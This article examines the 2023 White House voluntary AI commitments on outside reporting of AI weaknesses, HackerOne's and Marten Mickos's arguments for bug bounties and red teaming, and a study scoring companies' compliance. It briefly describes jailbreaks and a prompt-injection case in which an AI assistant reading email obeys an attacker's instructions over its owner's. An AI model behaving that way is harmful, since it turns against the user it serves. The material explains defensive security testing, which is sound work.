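# Marten Mickos, HackerOne and the 2023 White House voluntary AI commitments

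## What the companies promised about outside reports of AI weaknesses

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all American AI companies, made eight voluntary promises to the administration of President Joe Biden, grouped under safety, security and trust. Under safety, they promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, partly with outside experts, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. Under security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses. Under trust, they promised to make AI-generated sound and images recognisable, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, give priority to research on harms such as bias, and build AI for problems like cancer and climate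 change.

The fourth of these promises, the reporting commitment, extended to AI a practice from ordinary software security, where firms pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities in their code.

HackerOne, a San Francisco company founded in 2012, organises that practice for other firms. It did not sign the July 2023 commitments. *Serial CEO Marten Mickos Joins HackerOne* (Darrow, 2015) described it as a middleman between well-meaning hackers and companies that want to fix their software. Marten Mickos, a Finnish-born executive who had earlier run the database company MySQL AB, was its chief executive from November 2015 until Kara Sprague succeeded him in November 2024. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee (HackerOne, 2018), he said the company connected businesses and governments with hackers who find vulnerabilities before criminals do. HackerOne also had a commercial stake in AI testing.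 When it announced Sprague's appointment, it reported 200% growth over twelve months in its combined business of AI red teaming and penetration testing, in which a client hires people to try to break into its systems (HackerOne, 2024).

### Disclosure programmes, bug bounties and red teaming

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker could exploit. At its simplest, a vulnerability disclosure programme gives outsiders a place to report vulnerabilities and rules for doing so. HackerOne's *VDP vs BBP*, a help page for customers, lists five parts, none of which is payment: a statement of purpose, the products and types of weakness in scope, a promise not to punish or sue the finder (known as safe harbor), instructions for sending a report, and an explanation of how the company will judge it.

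In a bug bounty, the company also pays for valid reports, at prices it usually sets by severity. It can open the programme to everyone or invite only some people. Participants are ethical hackers, who look for vulnerabilities with permission, or at least in good faith, and report them to the owner. Somebody then has to check whether each report is real, how serious it is and what to fix first, which is called triage. The terms are not always used the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2020) summarises a 2020 federal memorandum that used "vulnerability disclosure program" to cover open disclosure policies, bounties and hired penetration testers.

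NIST, the US standards agency, defines AI red teaming in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as organised testing for faults and weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers taking part. HackerOne sells both red teaming and AI bug bounties, and its *AI Systems Testing* compares the two for buyers. A red-teaming exercise lasts 15 or 30 days. Between tens and hundreds of chosen specialists work through a threat model, a list of attacks and harms to try that the client has settled beforehand, and the client gets a report at the end. An AI bug bounty has no end date, is open to HackerOne's whole community of over two million researchers, and yields findings one at a time. The client pays for results in both. A 30-day exercise before launch cannot catch a weakness that arises a year later, for example after the developer has connected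 the model to people's email.

The term "red teaming" also covers different kinds of testing. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a competition at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, where thousands of people signed up to try to make eight language models misbehave. Some experts consider that closer to stress testing than to red teaming in cybersecurity, where testers imitate a real attack. One developer's red team may type prompts into a chat window while another's tries to steal the model. CSET concludes that a red-teamed model is not necessarily safe and secure.

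### Two ways to comply

In the reporting commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the signatories also recognise that AI systems may still have weaknesses after robust red teaming. Outside reporting therefore served as a way to find weaknesses missed by red teaming, which was the first of the eight promises.

The companies could choose either to establish "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" to encourage people to disclose weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors", or to "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty ...".

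Unsafe behaviour appears only in the first option. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon, or gives worse advice to one ethnic group than to another, has an AI flaw, a term that covers any reportable fault in an AI system. But this is not the kind of vulnerability that software bounties were set up to pay for, because nobody has broken in and no data has leaked. A company could therefore meet the wording of the second option by adding its chatbot to its bounty without changing which faults it pays for.

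Read literally, the second option required nothing new of OpenAI, which already ran a bug bounty programme. On 11 April 2023, three months before the White House event, OpenAI (2023) announced rewards of $200 to $20,000 for security flaws in its systems, through Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne. The programme covered ChatGPT, but according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, the rules excluded the content of prompts and responses unless the problem also had a verifiable effect on the security of a covered service. Someone who found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, and used it to make ChatGPT produce malicious code would ordinarily have earned nothing.

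OpenAI excluded safety problems in a model on the grounds that they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and it directed people to a separate form for reporting them. This reasoning has some merit, because a bounty pays per bug and a thousand differently worded prompts may produce the same bad behaviour. But the difficulty seems to lie more in setting a price than in whether a bounty can cover such problems at all. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for clients, recommends a fixed sum for each safety problem at a given severity, because there are many ways to trigger the same one. Its example is a possible $250 for a prompt that makes a model draw a picture with blood in it. The guide also gives "bias without security impact" as an example of what a client may rule out, so HackerOne's advice allows for narrow programmes too. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second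 public bounty, for safety and abuse problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks remained excluded, although the company invites researchers to private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risk.

Crisp and Keller (2023) explained in *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products* that Google had also widened its existing bounty programme to cover issues specific to AI, as part of its effort to implement the July promises. A company that takes this second route can still pay for a good deal, but the wording of the promises did not require it to.

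The sentence that creates the duty joins the two routes with "or", so a company that preferred the narrower route could point to that wording. The White House probably hoped that both routes would cover unsafe behaviour, and one could argue that it meant them to, since the title of the commitment refers to "issues and vulnerabilities" and its opening sentence to weaknesses in general.

### Which systems the promise covered

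The July document begins by limiting its scope. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models (those that produce text, images or other content) that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". To be covered, a new model would have to surpass those already released, such as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2.

The first option in the reporting commitment covers only "systems within scope". No company's released product was in scope on 21 July 2023, because the scope clause excluded every model then on the market. For example, OpenAI did not have to offer a new bounty, contest or prize for a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, since the clause covers only models beyond the frontier and GPT-4 is one of the models that define it. If OpenAI had later switched the chatbot to a stronger model, the product would have come into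 scope that day.

The second option has no such limit and refers to "AI systems". But it does not say all AI systems, and a company could instead choose the first option, which did not cover existing products. The limiting clause seems to apply to the reporting commitment, because the phrase "systems within scope" would otherwise have nothing to refer to. This is open to dispute, since the clause covers only commitments that mention "particular models" and the reporting commitment mentions systems. The companies probably made no firm promise about the chatbots that the public already had.

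*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, describes the explicit focus on frontier models as one of the notable things about the announcement. A frontier-only rule suits outside reporting badly, because outsiders mostly find faults in products they can use, and many of those run on older or smaller models. The rule does make sense for some of the other promises. If the worry is that a new model might help someone design a pathogen, the newest model is the one to test.

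In the White House fact sheet of the same day, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies undertake to facilitate the work of outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities in "their AI systems", with no restriction to future models. The fact sheet adds that some problems may persist after release and that a robust reporting mechanism lets companies find and fix them quickly. This wording plainly covers the GPT-4 chatbot. In other respects the fact sheet is the weaker of the two versions, because it mentions vulnerabilities but not unsafe behaviour, and because a company can "facilitate" reports with an unpaid disclosure programme.

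Ee and O'Brien noticed a similar mismatch in the promise on AI-generated content, which the fact sheet describes in general terms but the detailed list limits to audio and visual material. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that the agreement required the companies to engage third parties to look for vulnerabilities, which goes further than either the fact sheet or the detailed list. The detailed list is the better guide to what the signatories accepted. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces it in full, including the scope clause.

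### What the text left out

Federal agencies had been working under much more detailed rules since 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service, each agency had to publish a plain-language policy on which systems people may test and how, declare good-faith research authorised, promise not to take legal action over it, set up a channel for reports, and give timely feedback on their progress. The companies' reporting commitment lacks most of these requirements. It offers testers no safe harbor, so a company could run a bounty and still suspend or sue someone whose testing it disliked.

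The signatories also promised outsiders no more access than a paying customer gets, whereas HackerOne's guide advises clients to supply test accounts and set usage limits high enough for researchers to test thoroughly. The commitments set no deadline for starting a bounty program, answering a report or fixing the fault.

On publication, the commitment contains only the phrase "responsible disclosure", which it does not define. In security work the phrase usually means telling the owner first and the public later, but people have long disagreed about how much later, and about whether the owner may forbid publication altogether. OpenAI's 2023 bug bounty barred researchers from publishing what they had submitted, and the July commitment left the company free to keep that rule. Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security and a former policy chief at HackerOne, told TechTarget that the rule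 was "shortsighted", because flaws that OpenAI chose not to fix could still endanger people, who ought to know about them.

On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2023) reported that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, Morar and Trivedi (2023), analysts at the think tank New America, gave the companies some credit for "reasonably detailed statements of intent" but found the commitments vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines. The two analysts wanted target dates, independent audits and consequences for companies that fell short, with civil society groups helping to set the terms.

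The administration called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground. A short voluntary text that seven competitors could all sign was unlikely to specify repair times. Because the text was so brief, an outsider who reported a weakness to a slow or hostile company could not point to any clause the company had broken.

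### The September 2023 text

In September 2023 the White House announced a second round of commitments, from Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The fact sheet repeated the broad sentence about vulnerabilities in "their AI systems". The scope clause in the detailed list, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, now measured models against the most advanced model the signatory itself had produced, instead of the industry's frontier.

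For companies well behind OpenAI this was a real tightening, as a few cases show.

| System | July 2023 clause | September 2023 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot already on the market, running on its maker's best model | Outside | Outside |
| New model, stronger than every model then released | Inside | Inside |
| New model, better than its maker's earlier ones but weaker than GPT-4 | Outside | Inside |
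| New small model, weaker than its maker's best | Outside | Outside |

Under the July wording, a company in the third row could have kept releasing better models for some time without any of them falling within scope. The new clause, however, is unclear about a firm that builds its products on another company's model and has none of its own to measure against.

Other additions loosened the commitments. According to a new sentence in the preamble, different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles, and how a company ranks and manages risks depends on what each system can do. The promises on red teaming and information sharing now include the phrase "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", and red teams need to examine the listed dangers only where they are relevant to the model's capabilities and use. A company that sells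 business software could reasonably cite these lines to explain why it did less than a developer of frontier models.

The wording of the reporting commitment did not change. The eight new companies accepted the same two options, and still only the first mentioned unsafe behaviour. In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to sign the voluntary commitments. The White House described this in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) as further cementing the commitments as "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

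## What Mickos and HackerOne said

Neither Mickos nor HackerOne appears to have commented publicly on the July 2023 commitments in the weeks after the White House announced them. A partner organisation, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, did comment. Its *Companies Commit to White House's Call for Secure and Trusted AI*, published on the day of the announcement, described the package as potentially powerful. In April 2023 the Center and HackerOne had co-founded the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for people who look for vulnerabilities in good faith. But the Center was not writing for HackerOne, and Google, one of the seven signatories, also helped to found the Council.

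HackerOne spoke publicly about policy on other occasions. When HackerOne (2023) announced the Council, Mickos said joining it would "expedite how quickly we can reach policymakers to shape their agendas". On 24 August, five weeks after the White House event, HackerOne (2023) endorsed the Federal Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act, a bill to make federal contractors adopt vulnerability disclosure policies. Mickos thanked its sponsor, Congresswoman Nancy Mace, and said the company supported her efforts to pass it. In July 2025, after Mickos had left, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, welcomed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Enterprise Security Tech reported.

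Mickos's silence on the commitments is not evidence for or against them. He may have thought little of a promise that nobody could enforce, or he may have been busy with other matters. On 2 August 2023, he told staff in *Company Update* (Mickos, 2023) that he was cutting up to about 12% of jobs.

Shortly before 10 August, HackerOne published *Generative AI and Security* by its co-founder Michiel Prins. He predicted that attackers would benefit more from generative AI than defenders, at least in the short term, and that companies rushing to add AI features would create new ways into their systems. He advised customers who already ran a bug bounty to consider a campaign on those features. For features not yet released, he offered a time-limited test by selected hackers. The article does not mention the commitments that seven AI companies had just made.

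### Mickos on deployed systems

Mickos (2023) argued for outside testing in general, without mentioning AI, in *Why this moment in cybersecurity calls for embracing hackers*, published on 25 August. He wrote that every sensible company tests its code before release, but many vulnerabilities "don't exist until the code is actually deployed". He added that outsiders do not share the blind spots of people who have spent years making the same product, and that most companies lack the staff to test continuously.

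Mickos repeated most of this in an interview with Horton (2023), in *The global cybersecurity crisis*, published on 2 November, but now he said that many vulnerabilities "only emerge" after deployment. This is a weaker claim than saying that they do not exist before deployment, because a vulnerability that emerges later may have been in the code all along. One that did not exist before deployment must come from the surroundings, such as a badly configured server.

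His example was a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of Java logging software, that let attackers take complete control of servers in 2021. HackerOne's community sent customers more than 1,350 reports about it and earned over $142,000. A company could have passed a careful security test shortly before the flaw became known and still have needed those reports, because attackers had since learned something new about the same software.

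The reporting commitment is based on a similar idea, that red teaming may miss some weaknesses. Mickos went further by calling for continuous testing, whereas a signatory could comply by holding a contest. The similarity is not evidence that he influenced the text or approved of it. The idea was common in software security, and OpenAI had already accepted it in April 2023, when it opened its bug bounty on the grounds that flaws can emerge in any complex technology.

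Mickos applied the argument to AI in a signed essay, HackerOne's *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge in Cybersecurity*. The essay is undated, but he probably wrote it around 26 October 2023, when HackerOne (2023) announced the milestone it celebrates, $300 million in payments to hackers. He called vulnerability disclosure "a must-have practice for anyone who develops and deploys software". He also set out an order of work for products that use AI: source code audits during development, penetration tests and AI red teaming at deployment and at regular intervals afterwards, and a continuous bug bounty.

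Mickos also reported that HackerOne had signed up "leading AI companies" that year, without naming them, and that existing customers were adding AI deployments to their bounties. He did not mention that the second option in the reporting commitment describes almost the same step. To show that government now supported disclosure, he cited the rules for federal agencies and a March 2023 White House statement that promised to encourage disclosure "across all technology types and sectors". The July commitments would have been better evidence because they were newer and specifically about AI.

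At the RSA security conference in 2024, Mickos said that "you always need a human in the loop", according to NYSE's *HackerOne CEO Marten Mickos on Outmatching Cybercriminals*. In August that year, HackerOne (2024) quoted him as saying that companies hire outside researchers to avoid "a costly cybersecurity incident or embarrassing AI deployment". An AI deployment can be embarrassing without a security breach, so by then his case for hiring them probably extended to AI flaws such as offensive output.

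HumanX's *Marten Mickos*, a conference organiser's undated summary of a podcast, is mostly paraphrase. Mickos was still chief executive, so the interview took place before the handover to Sprague. He granted that "evil empires" might misuse AI but thought the greatest risks often came from organisations' own oversights, including inadequate internal testing. He offered companies a 90-day plan that began with red teaming the AI tools they already had, and warned them not to rush to replace security practices built up over decades. This supports outside testing somewhat less than his 2023 articles did, because if poor internal testing causes many of the problems, a company could solve some of them by improving its own testing.

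### Prins on the executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to share their red-teaming results with the government. In The CyberWire's *Red-teaming and standards development in President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2023), Prins commended the administration for endorsing red teaming and thereby recognising what ethical hackers could contribute. He called testing in realistic scenarios "the fastest way to significantly improve the security of these models".

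This was clear praise for a White House AI policy, but not for the July commitments. It is also in slight tension with Mickos's argument that testing before release is not enough, since the administration wanted red teaming to establish that systems were safe before their release.

Prins supported his statement with figures from HackerOne's annual report, for which the company surveyed more than 2,000 hackers. Of the hackers on HackerOne's platform, 55% expected generative AI tools to become a major target for them in the coming years, and 62% planned to specialise in the OWASP Top Ten for large language models, a list of leading security risks in applications built on such models.

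These figures measure intentions, however. Mickos gave Horton another figure from that report: 7% of ethical hackers specialised in generative AI tools, while 98% focused on websites. He also called the supply of hackers "virtually limitless". But *An Emerging Playbook for AI Red Teaming With HackerOne*, by Rice, Sherrets and Prins, reports just over 750 active hackers who specialised in AI testing. The company advertised a community of two million at the time.

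### From ordinary software to AI models

Mickos never set out his case formally. Pieced together from the essay and interviews, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Testing before release misses some weaknesses, and others arise only once a system is in use.
2. Systems and attackers' methods keep changing, so test results go out of date.
3. A large and varied group of outsiders will find weaknesses that a company's own staff and tools miss.
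4. The company can fix what the outsiders find.
5. Anyone who deploys software should therefore invite outsiders to test it continuously.

Mickos mostly assumed that problems could be fixed. He told HumanX that HackerOne was a "bearer of bad news that becomes good news" once the client has fixed the problem.

The claim that some weaknesses arise only in use is, if anything, stronger for AI. The hacker Joseph Thacker gave Prins the example of prompt injection in *The Hacker Perspective on Generative AI and Cybersecurity*. An attacker emails instructions to someone whose AI assistant reads and answers messages, and the assistant follows the attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. A developer who tests the model before connecting it to an inbox cannot see what an attacker could do with that inbox.

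Some evidence also suggests that outsiders find a lot. Prins thought the DEF CON competition had "proved the value" of such exercises, but its large turnout does not establish how many serious faults people found. Rice and colleagues report more informative results from a smaller exercise, in which 18 testers produced 26 valid findings in the first 24 hours and more than 100 in two weeks. That is an average of nearly six new findings a day after the first day, which suggests that a short test would have missed many of them. But HackerOne chose the testers and published the count, and two weeks of results cannot show whether a bounty would still be worth its cost in its third year.

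The argument is weakest on repair. A programmer can often fix faulty code and check that the reported attack no longer works. A language model's developer can train it to refuse a request or filter its output, but a differently worded prompt may get the same result. Thacker said "the jury is out" on whether anyone can solve prompt injection, though he thought it could be solved. OpenAI had given a related reason for leaving model safety out of its 2023 bounty.

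After the executive order, Rice and colleagues at HackerOne wrote that bug bounties had proven effective for security vulnerabilities, "but AI safety requires a new approach". They recommended teams of 15 to 25 chosen testers, working for 15 to 60 days and usually in private. Clients would pay each tester a fixed fee plus rewards for particular results. They reported that clients had adopted testing with no end date in "at least a handful of cases". HackerOne's *RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2024) advised handling non-security flaws separately, with different staff. In 2025, Cohen and Sherrets wrote in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* of adapting cybersecurity methods to AI, which implies that they did not expect to transfer them unchanged.

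Mickos's conclusion therefore applies well to security vulnerabilities in products built on AI. If an assistant leaks someone's email, the company can often restrict what the assistant may read or send, even if the model remains easy to fool. Outsiders can also find unsafe behaviour in the model itself, but a continuous bounty is harder to justify when each report leads to only a partial repair. It may still be worthwhile, because once someone reports a fault, a company that cannot fix it can warn users or withdraw a feature.

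### HackerOne's commercial interest

HackerOne earns money when companies accept this argument. It listed Google and Microsoft as customers in April 2023, and HackerOne (2025) named Amazon and Anthropic. Four of the seven signatories have therefore been customers at some point, and HackerOne could gain business if they widened their bounties. The company's articles on AI testing tend to end with an offer of services. Cohen's *Unlocking Trust in AI* lists the executive order, the European Union's AI Act and statements by the G7 governments as reasons to test AI systems, but again omits the July commitments, and then recommends HackerOne.

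This interest helps explain why Mickos made the case so often and why his examples are successes. It is also a reason to be careful with claims that outsiders cannot easily check, such as his assurance to Horton that hackers spare companies many false positives. In that interview he also said it was "widely accepted" that ethical hackers are indispensable, and cited a survey in which 88% of security professionals saw a positive impact. Three weeks earlier, HackerOne's *Half of Security Professionals Choose Cybersecurity Risk Over Working with Ethical Hackers* (2023) had reported that 52% would rather accept undiscovered vulnerabilities than work with hackers. The two findings are compatible, and Mickos acknowledged that many firms remained distrustful, but he left out the 52% figure.

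The commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, and organisations that do not sell bounties have reached similar conclusions. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, published a memo arguing that companies test generative models before deployment but not adequately afterwards. Google's *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* says generative AI raises different concerns from traditional security, but welcomes outside researchers who can find new vulnerabilities. As a signatory, Google had its own reason to say this, but it pays for bounties instead of selling them.

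HackerOne's interest matters more to the choice of remedy. A company could accept everything Mickos said about deployed systems and still run its own bounty, as Google does, or hire Bugcrowd. HackerOne has also argued for measures that would help its competitors. Its *Public Policy* lists filings supporting legal protection for AI researchers, who may report their findings through any firm or none.

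Since Mickos left, HackerOne has changed its view of where the main difficulty lies. In August 2023 Mickos wrote that hackers would find vulnerabilities "unfindable by any other method". Cohen wrote in *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order* that by June 2026 advanced AI models were finding vulnerabilities faster than organisations could respond. Cohen reported a 92% rise in submissions to HackerOne in a year and wrote that discovery was "no longer the problem". Sprague made the same point in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, saying that companies now struggle more to fix vulnerabilities before attackers use them than to find them.

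## Whether the companies kept the promise

By the end of 2024, all seven original signatories had a bounty that covered at least some of their AI systems. That was enough to keep the reporting commitment, if one takes the "or" between its two options literally. Of the nine later signatories, only Adobe had such a bounty. The evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), for which Wang, Huang and two other researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford searched the public documents of all 16 signatories for signs that they had done what they promised. The researchers put the average for the reporting commitment at only 34%, because they did not treat the two options as alternatives.

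### How the researchers scored the companies

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. Seven came from the promise to publish reports on models, and two from the commitment on vulnerability reporting. For each company, the researchers counted only evidence the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. They read blog posts, technical reports, policies and bug bounty pages, and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find more. For indicators about a particular model, they judged the company's flagship, which for OpenAI was o1.

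Two of the four researchers each scored all 480 combinations independently. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and all four settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

Each company's score is the share of the 30 indicators it satisfied, and the mean was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67% and Inflection 37%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The two extra months can hardly explain this gap, and the researchers suspect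 that the July promises were closer to what the first seven companies were doing anyway.

The mean somewhat overstates the companies' performance. Companies whose main models produce no sound or images received all four points for labelling such content, and Palantir received three points for protecting model weights because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Without the indicators that did not apply, the mean falls to about 50%.

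Google's score shows how the method works. It satisfied 23 of the 30 indicators:

| Commitment | Google's points |
|---|---|
| Red teaming | 2 of 3 |
| Sharing information on risks | 3 of 4 |
| Protecting model weights | 1 of 3 |
| Outside reporting | 1 of 2 |
| Labelling AI-generated content | 4 of 4 |
| Public reports on models | 6 of 7 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 of 4 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 |

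Google earned its point for outside reporting by extending its existing bounty to attacks specific to generative AI. It missed the other point, for establishing a bounty, contest or prize, because it had added AI to an old programme instead of starting a new one. Google therefore scored 50% on the reporting commitment, even though the commitment's second option was to add AI to an existing programme.

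### Scores for outside reporting

To earn the point for a new bounty, contest or prize, a company had to reward outsiders for disclosing both vulnerabilities and safety problems in its models. The programme had to cover the company's flagship model or AI system, and the company had to publish how to take part and roughly what the programme did. A general company-wide bounty did not count. The point for an existing bounty was easier to earn, since a company only had to extend it to AI, for example by adding parts of its flagship model or new categories of vulnerability.

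Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned both points. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta earned one. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI earned none. The companies' average score was lower only on the promise to protect model weights.

The 34% average understates how many companies complied. The five companies with one point had each taken one of the two routes, so eight of the 16 had kept the promise as worded. Inflection could not have earned the second point because it had no earlier bounty to extend. The average was 71% among the seven original signatories and 6% among the nine later ones.

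In other respects the marking was lenient. Anthropic earned both points with a single bounty, one for running it and one for expanding it. For OpenAI, the researchers cite the same 2023 company page twice and justify the second point by saying that OpenAI had expanded its bounty to include "model issues". This seems to conflict with the rules OpenAI published in April 2023, which excluded safety problems in a model. A stricter marker would probably have withheld the point for a new bounty, which required rewards for safety problems, and given OpenAI the same score as Google.

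The eight companies with no points failed for different reasons. The researchers found nothing relevant from IBM, Nvidia or Stability AI, and no mention of AI in Palantir's bounties. Scale AI had offered prizes for contributions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard test questions, but these did not reward anyone for disclosing a weakness. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

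Two of the zeros are more debatable. Apple had extended its bounty to Private Cloud Compute, its system for processing AI requests privately, but the researchers decided that this did not count as including AI systems. A security flaw there could presumably expose what people had asked Apple's AI, so Apple could reasonably have received a point. Cohere ran an invite-only bounty through Bugcrowd but published too little about it for the researchers to assess, while Inflection's closed pilot, which was also invite-only, passed.

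### What public documents can show

A zero in this study means the researchers did not find enough documentation. The company may still have done the work, since only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything. A company also has good reason to say little about how it protects model weights, because describing its defences could help a thief.

A bounty depends on people knowing it exists, so secrecy makes less sense for one. Wang and colleagues found the low scores surprising for this reason, and linked them to other research on companies' unclear protections for outside testers. If a careful search finds no public bounty for a company's AI, there probably was none. The search is much weaker evidence about private programmes, because their invited testers may be the only outsiders who know the terms.

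A point shows only that a programme existed and roughly what it covered, not how many reports the company received, what it paid, or whether it fixed anything. Inflection's closed pilot earned the same point as Microsoft's AI bounty. A company could also have earned a point for a bounty that rewarded reports of ways to steal data but ignored reports of dangerous advice, because the test for existing bounties did not cover unsafe behaviour.

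The scores also don't measure whether the promise changed what the companies did. OpenAI's bounty predated the White House event, and Google or Meta might have added AI to theirs without government prompting. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making such commitments, partly so that the public can tell what they did differently as a result.

Eight of the signatories had published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, but the researchers did not always accept them. They rejected Meta's claim that it had shared information with other companies by releasing material publicly, as well as Salesforce's claim about its bounty. They were more positive about Anthropic's page listing its commitments and what it has done about each, but did not treat it as proof that the company had met them.

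An earlier check relied even more on the companies' word. For the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red teaming and watermarking but less evidence of progress on outside reporting. The two checks broadly agree, but neither had access to the companies' internal workings.

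### The original signatories' programmes

The programmes that earned the original seven companies their points differed considerably. The table shows them as they stood at the end of 2024, according to the researchers.

| Company | New bounty, contest or prize | AI in an existing bounty | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | Yes | Vulnerability research programme that accepts reports on generative AI |
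| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Invite-only bounty for model safety problems, later extended to universal jailbreaks |
| Google | No | Yes | Existing bounty, extended to attacks specific to generative AI |
| Inflection | Yes | No | Closed pilot for invited security researchers |
| Meta | No | Yes | Existing bounty for privacy and security problems, including those in its language models |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | AI bounty, and a bounty for its Copilot assistant under existing terms |
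| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Bounty for its systems |

Anthropic's programme is the clearest case of a company paying people to find unsafe behaviour in the model itself. It pays for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. This partly answers OpenAI's objection to bounties for safety problems, because a universal jailbreak is closer to a single fault, and a developer can test whether a repair has stopped it.

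Anthropic, a HackerOne customer, limited its programme to testers it invited, which gave up some of the advantage that Mickos saw in a large and varied crowd. The restriction is arguably reasonable, because a method that gets dangerous information out of a model is risky to share, and a company can vet invited testers and agree with them in advance on how to handle what they find.

Meta's bounty is closer to ordinary software security. Its stated purpose covers reports that a model leaked private data, but apparently not reports that a model gave harmful advice, unless the advice also created a privacy or security problem. Meta had still complied with the second option. Amazon takes its reports through HackerOne, and the researchers gave it a point because the programme accepts submissions about generative AI, though that doesn't establish how the programme treats unsafe behaviour.

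In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second public bounty, for safety and abuse problems, which would better support the full score it received for 2024.

### Whether anyone could enforce the promise

Critics objected within days to the commitments being voluntary. On 24 July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the White House had not explained how it would hold the companies to account. EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, welcomed the administration's effort but called on Congress and federal regulators to set enforceable rules on fairness, transparency, privacy and civil rights. EPIC summarised the reporting commitment as "exploration of AI vulnerability bug bounties", which is weaker than what the companies had signed.

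A day later a lawyer at the firm Kelley Drye disputed the widespread assumption that nobody could enforce the promises. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, already had the power to do so. The argument runs as follows:

1. The FTC can act against a company that makes a promise to consumers and does not deliver, wherever the company made the promise.
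2. This includes promises to follow voluntary principles. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.
3. Senior officials of all seven companies publicly affirmed the commitments at the White House, and several companies repeated or explained them on their own websites.
4. The FTC can therefore treat a broken commitment as a deceptive statement. State authorities have almost identical powers.

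The lawyer conceded that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies leeway, but pointed out that the FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it makes on a reasonable consumer. That could matter for outside reporting, because an ordinary reader of the White House fact sheet would think the promise covered the chatbots already on sale, regardless of the scope clause in the detailed list.

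A case about the reporting commitment would still be difficult. The lawyer cited testing and public reports on models, not bounties, as examples of promises the FTC could act on immediately. All seven original signatories could point to some programme that covered AI. The FTC would have a stronger case against a later signatory with no visible programme, and unlike Wang and colleagues, it can demand internal documents. But it would probably also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot because its maker offers bounties for reporting flaws.

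Despite their disagreement, EPIC and the lawyer both said that the commitments were no substitute for legislation. The FTC can hold a company to what it said, but it cannot use a deception case to add a repair deadline or a safe harbor that the company never promised. A company that fears such a case may also promise less next time. The FTC can therefore act against a company that signs and does nothing, but it can do little about one that runs a narrow bounty.

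Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, was more concerned with what the commitments left out. In letters to the heads of all seven companies on 16 August (Office of Senator Warner, 2023), he praised the commitments but objected that some applied only to the companies' largest models. He wrote that less capable models were also open to misuse and attack, and could cause the most frequent problems because more people used them. He asked each company to extend all the July commitments to those models and to make new promises to prevent particular abuses, including non-consensual sexual images, social scoring, and help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical agents. Like EPIC, he thought Congress was responsible for making binding rules.

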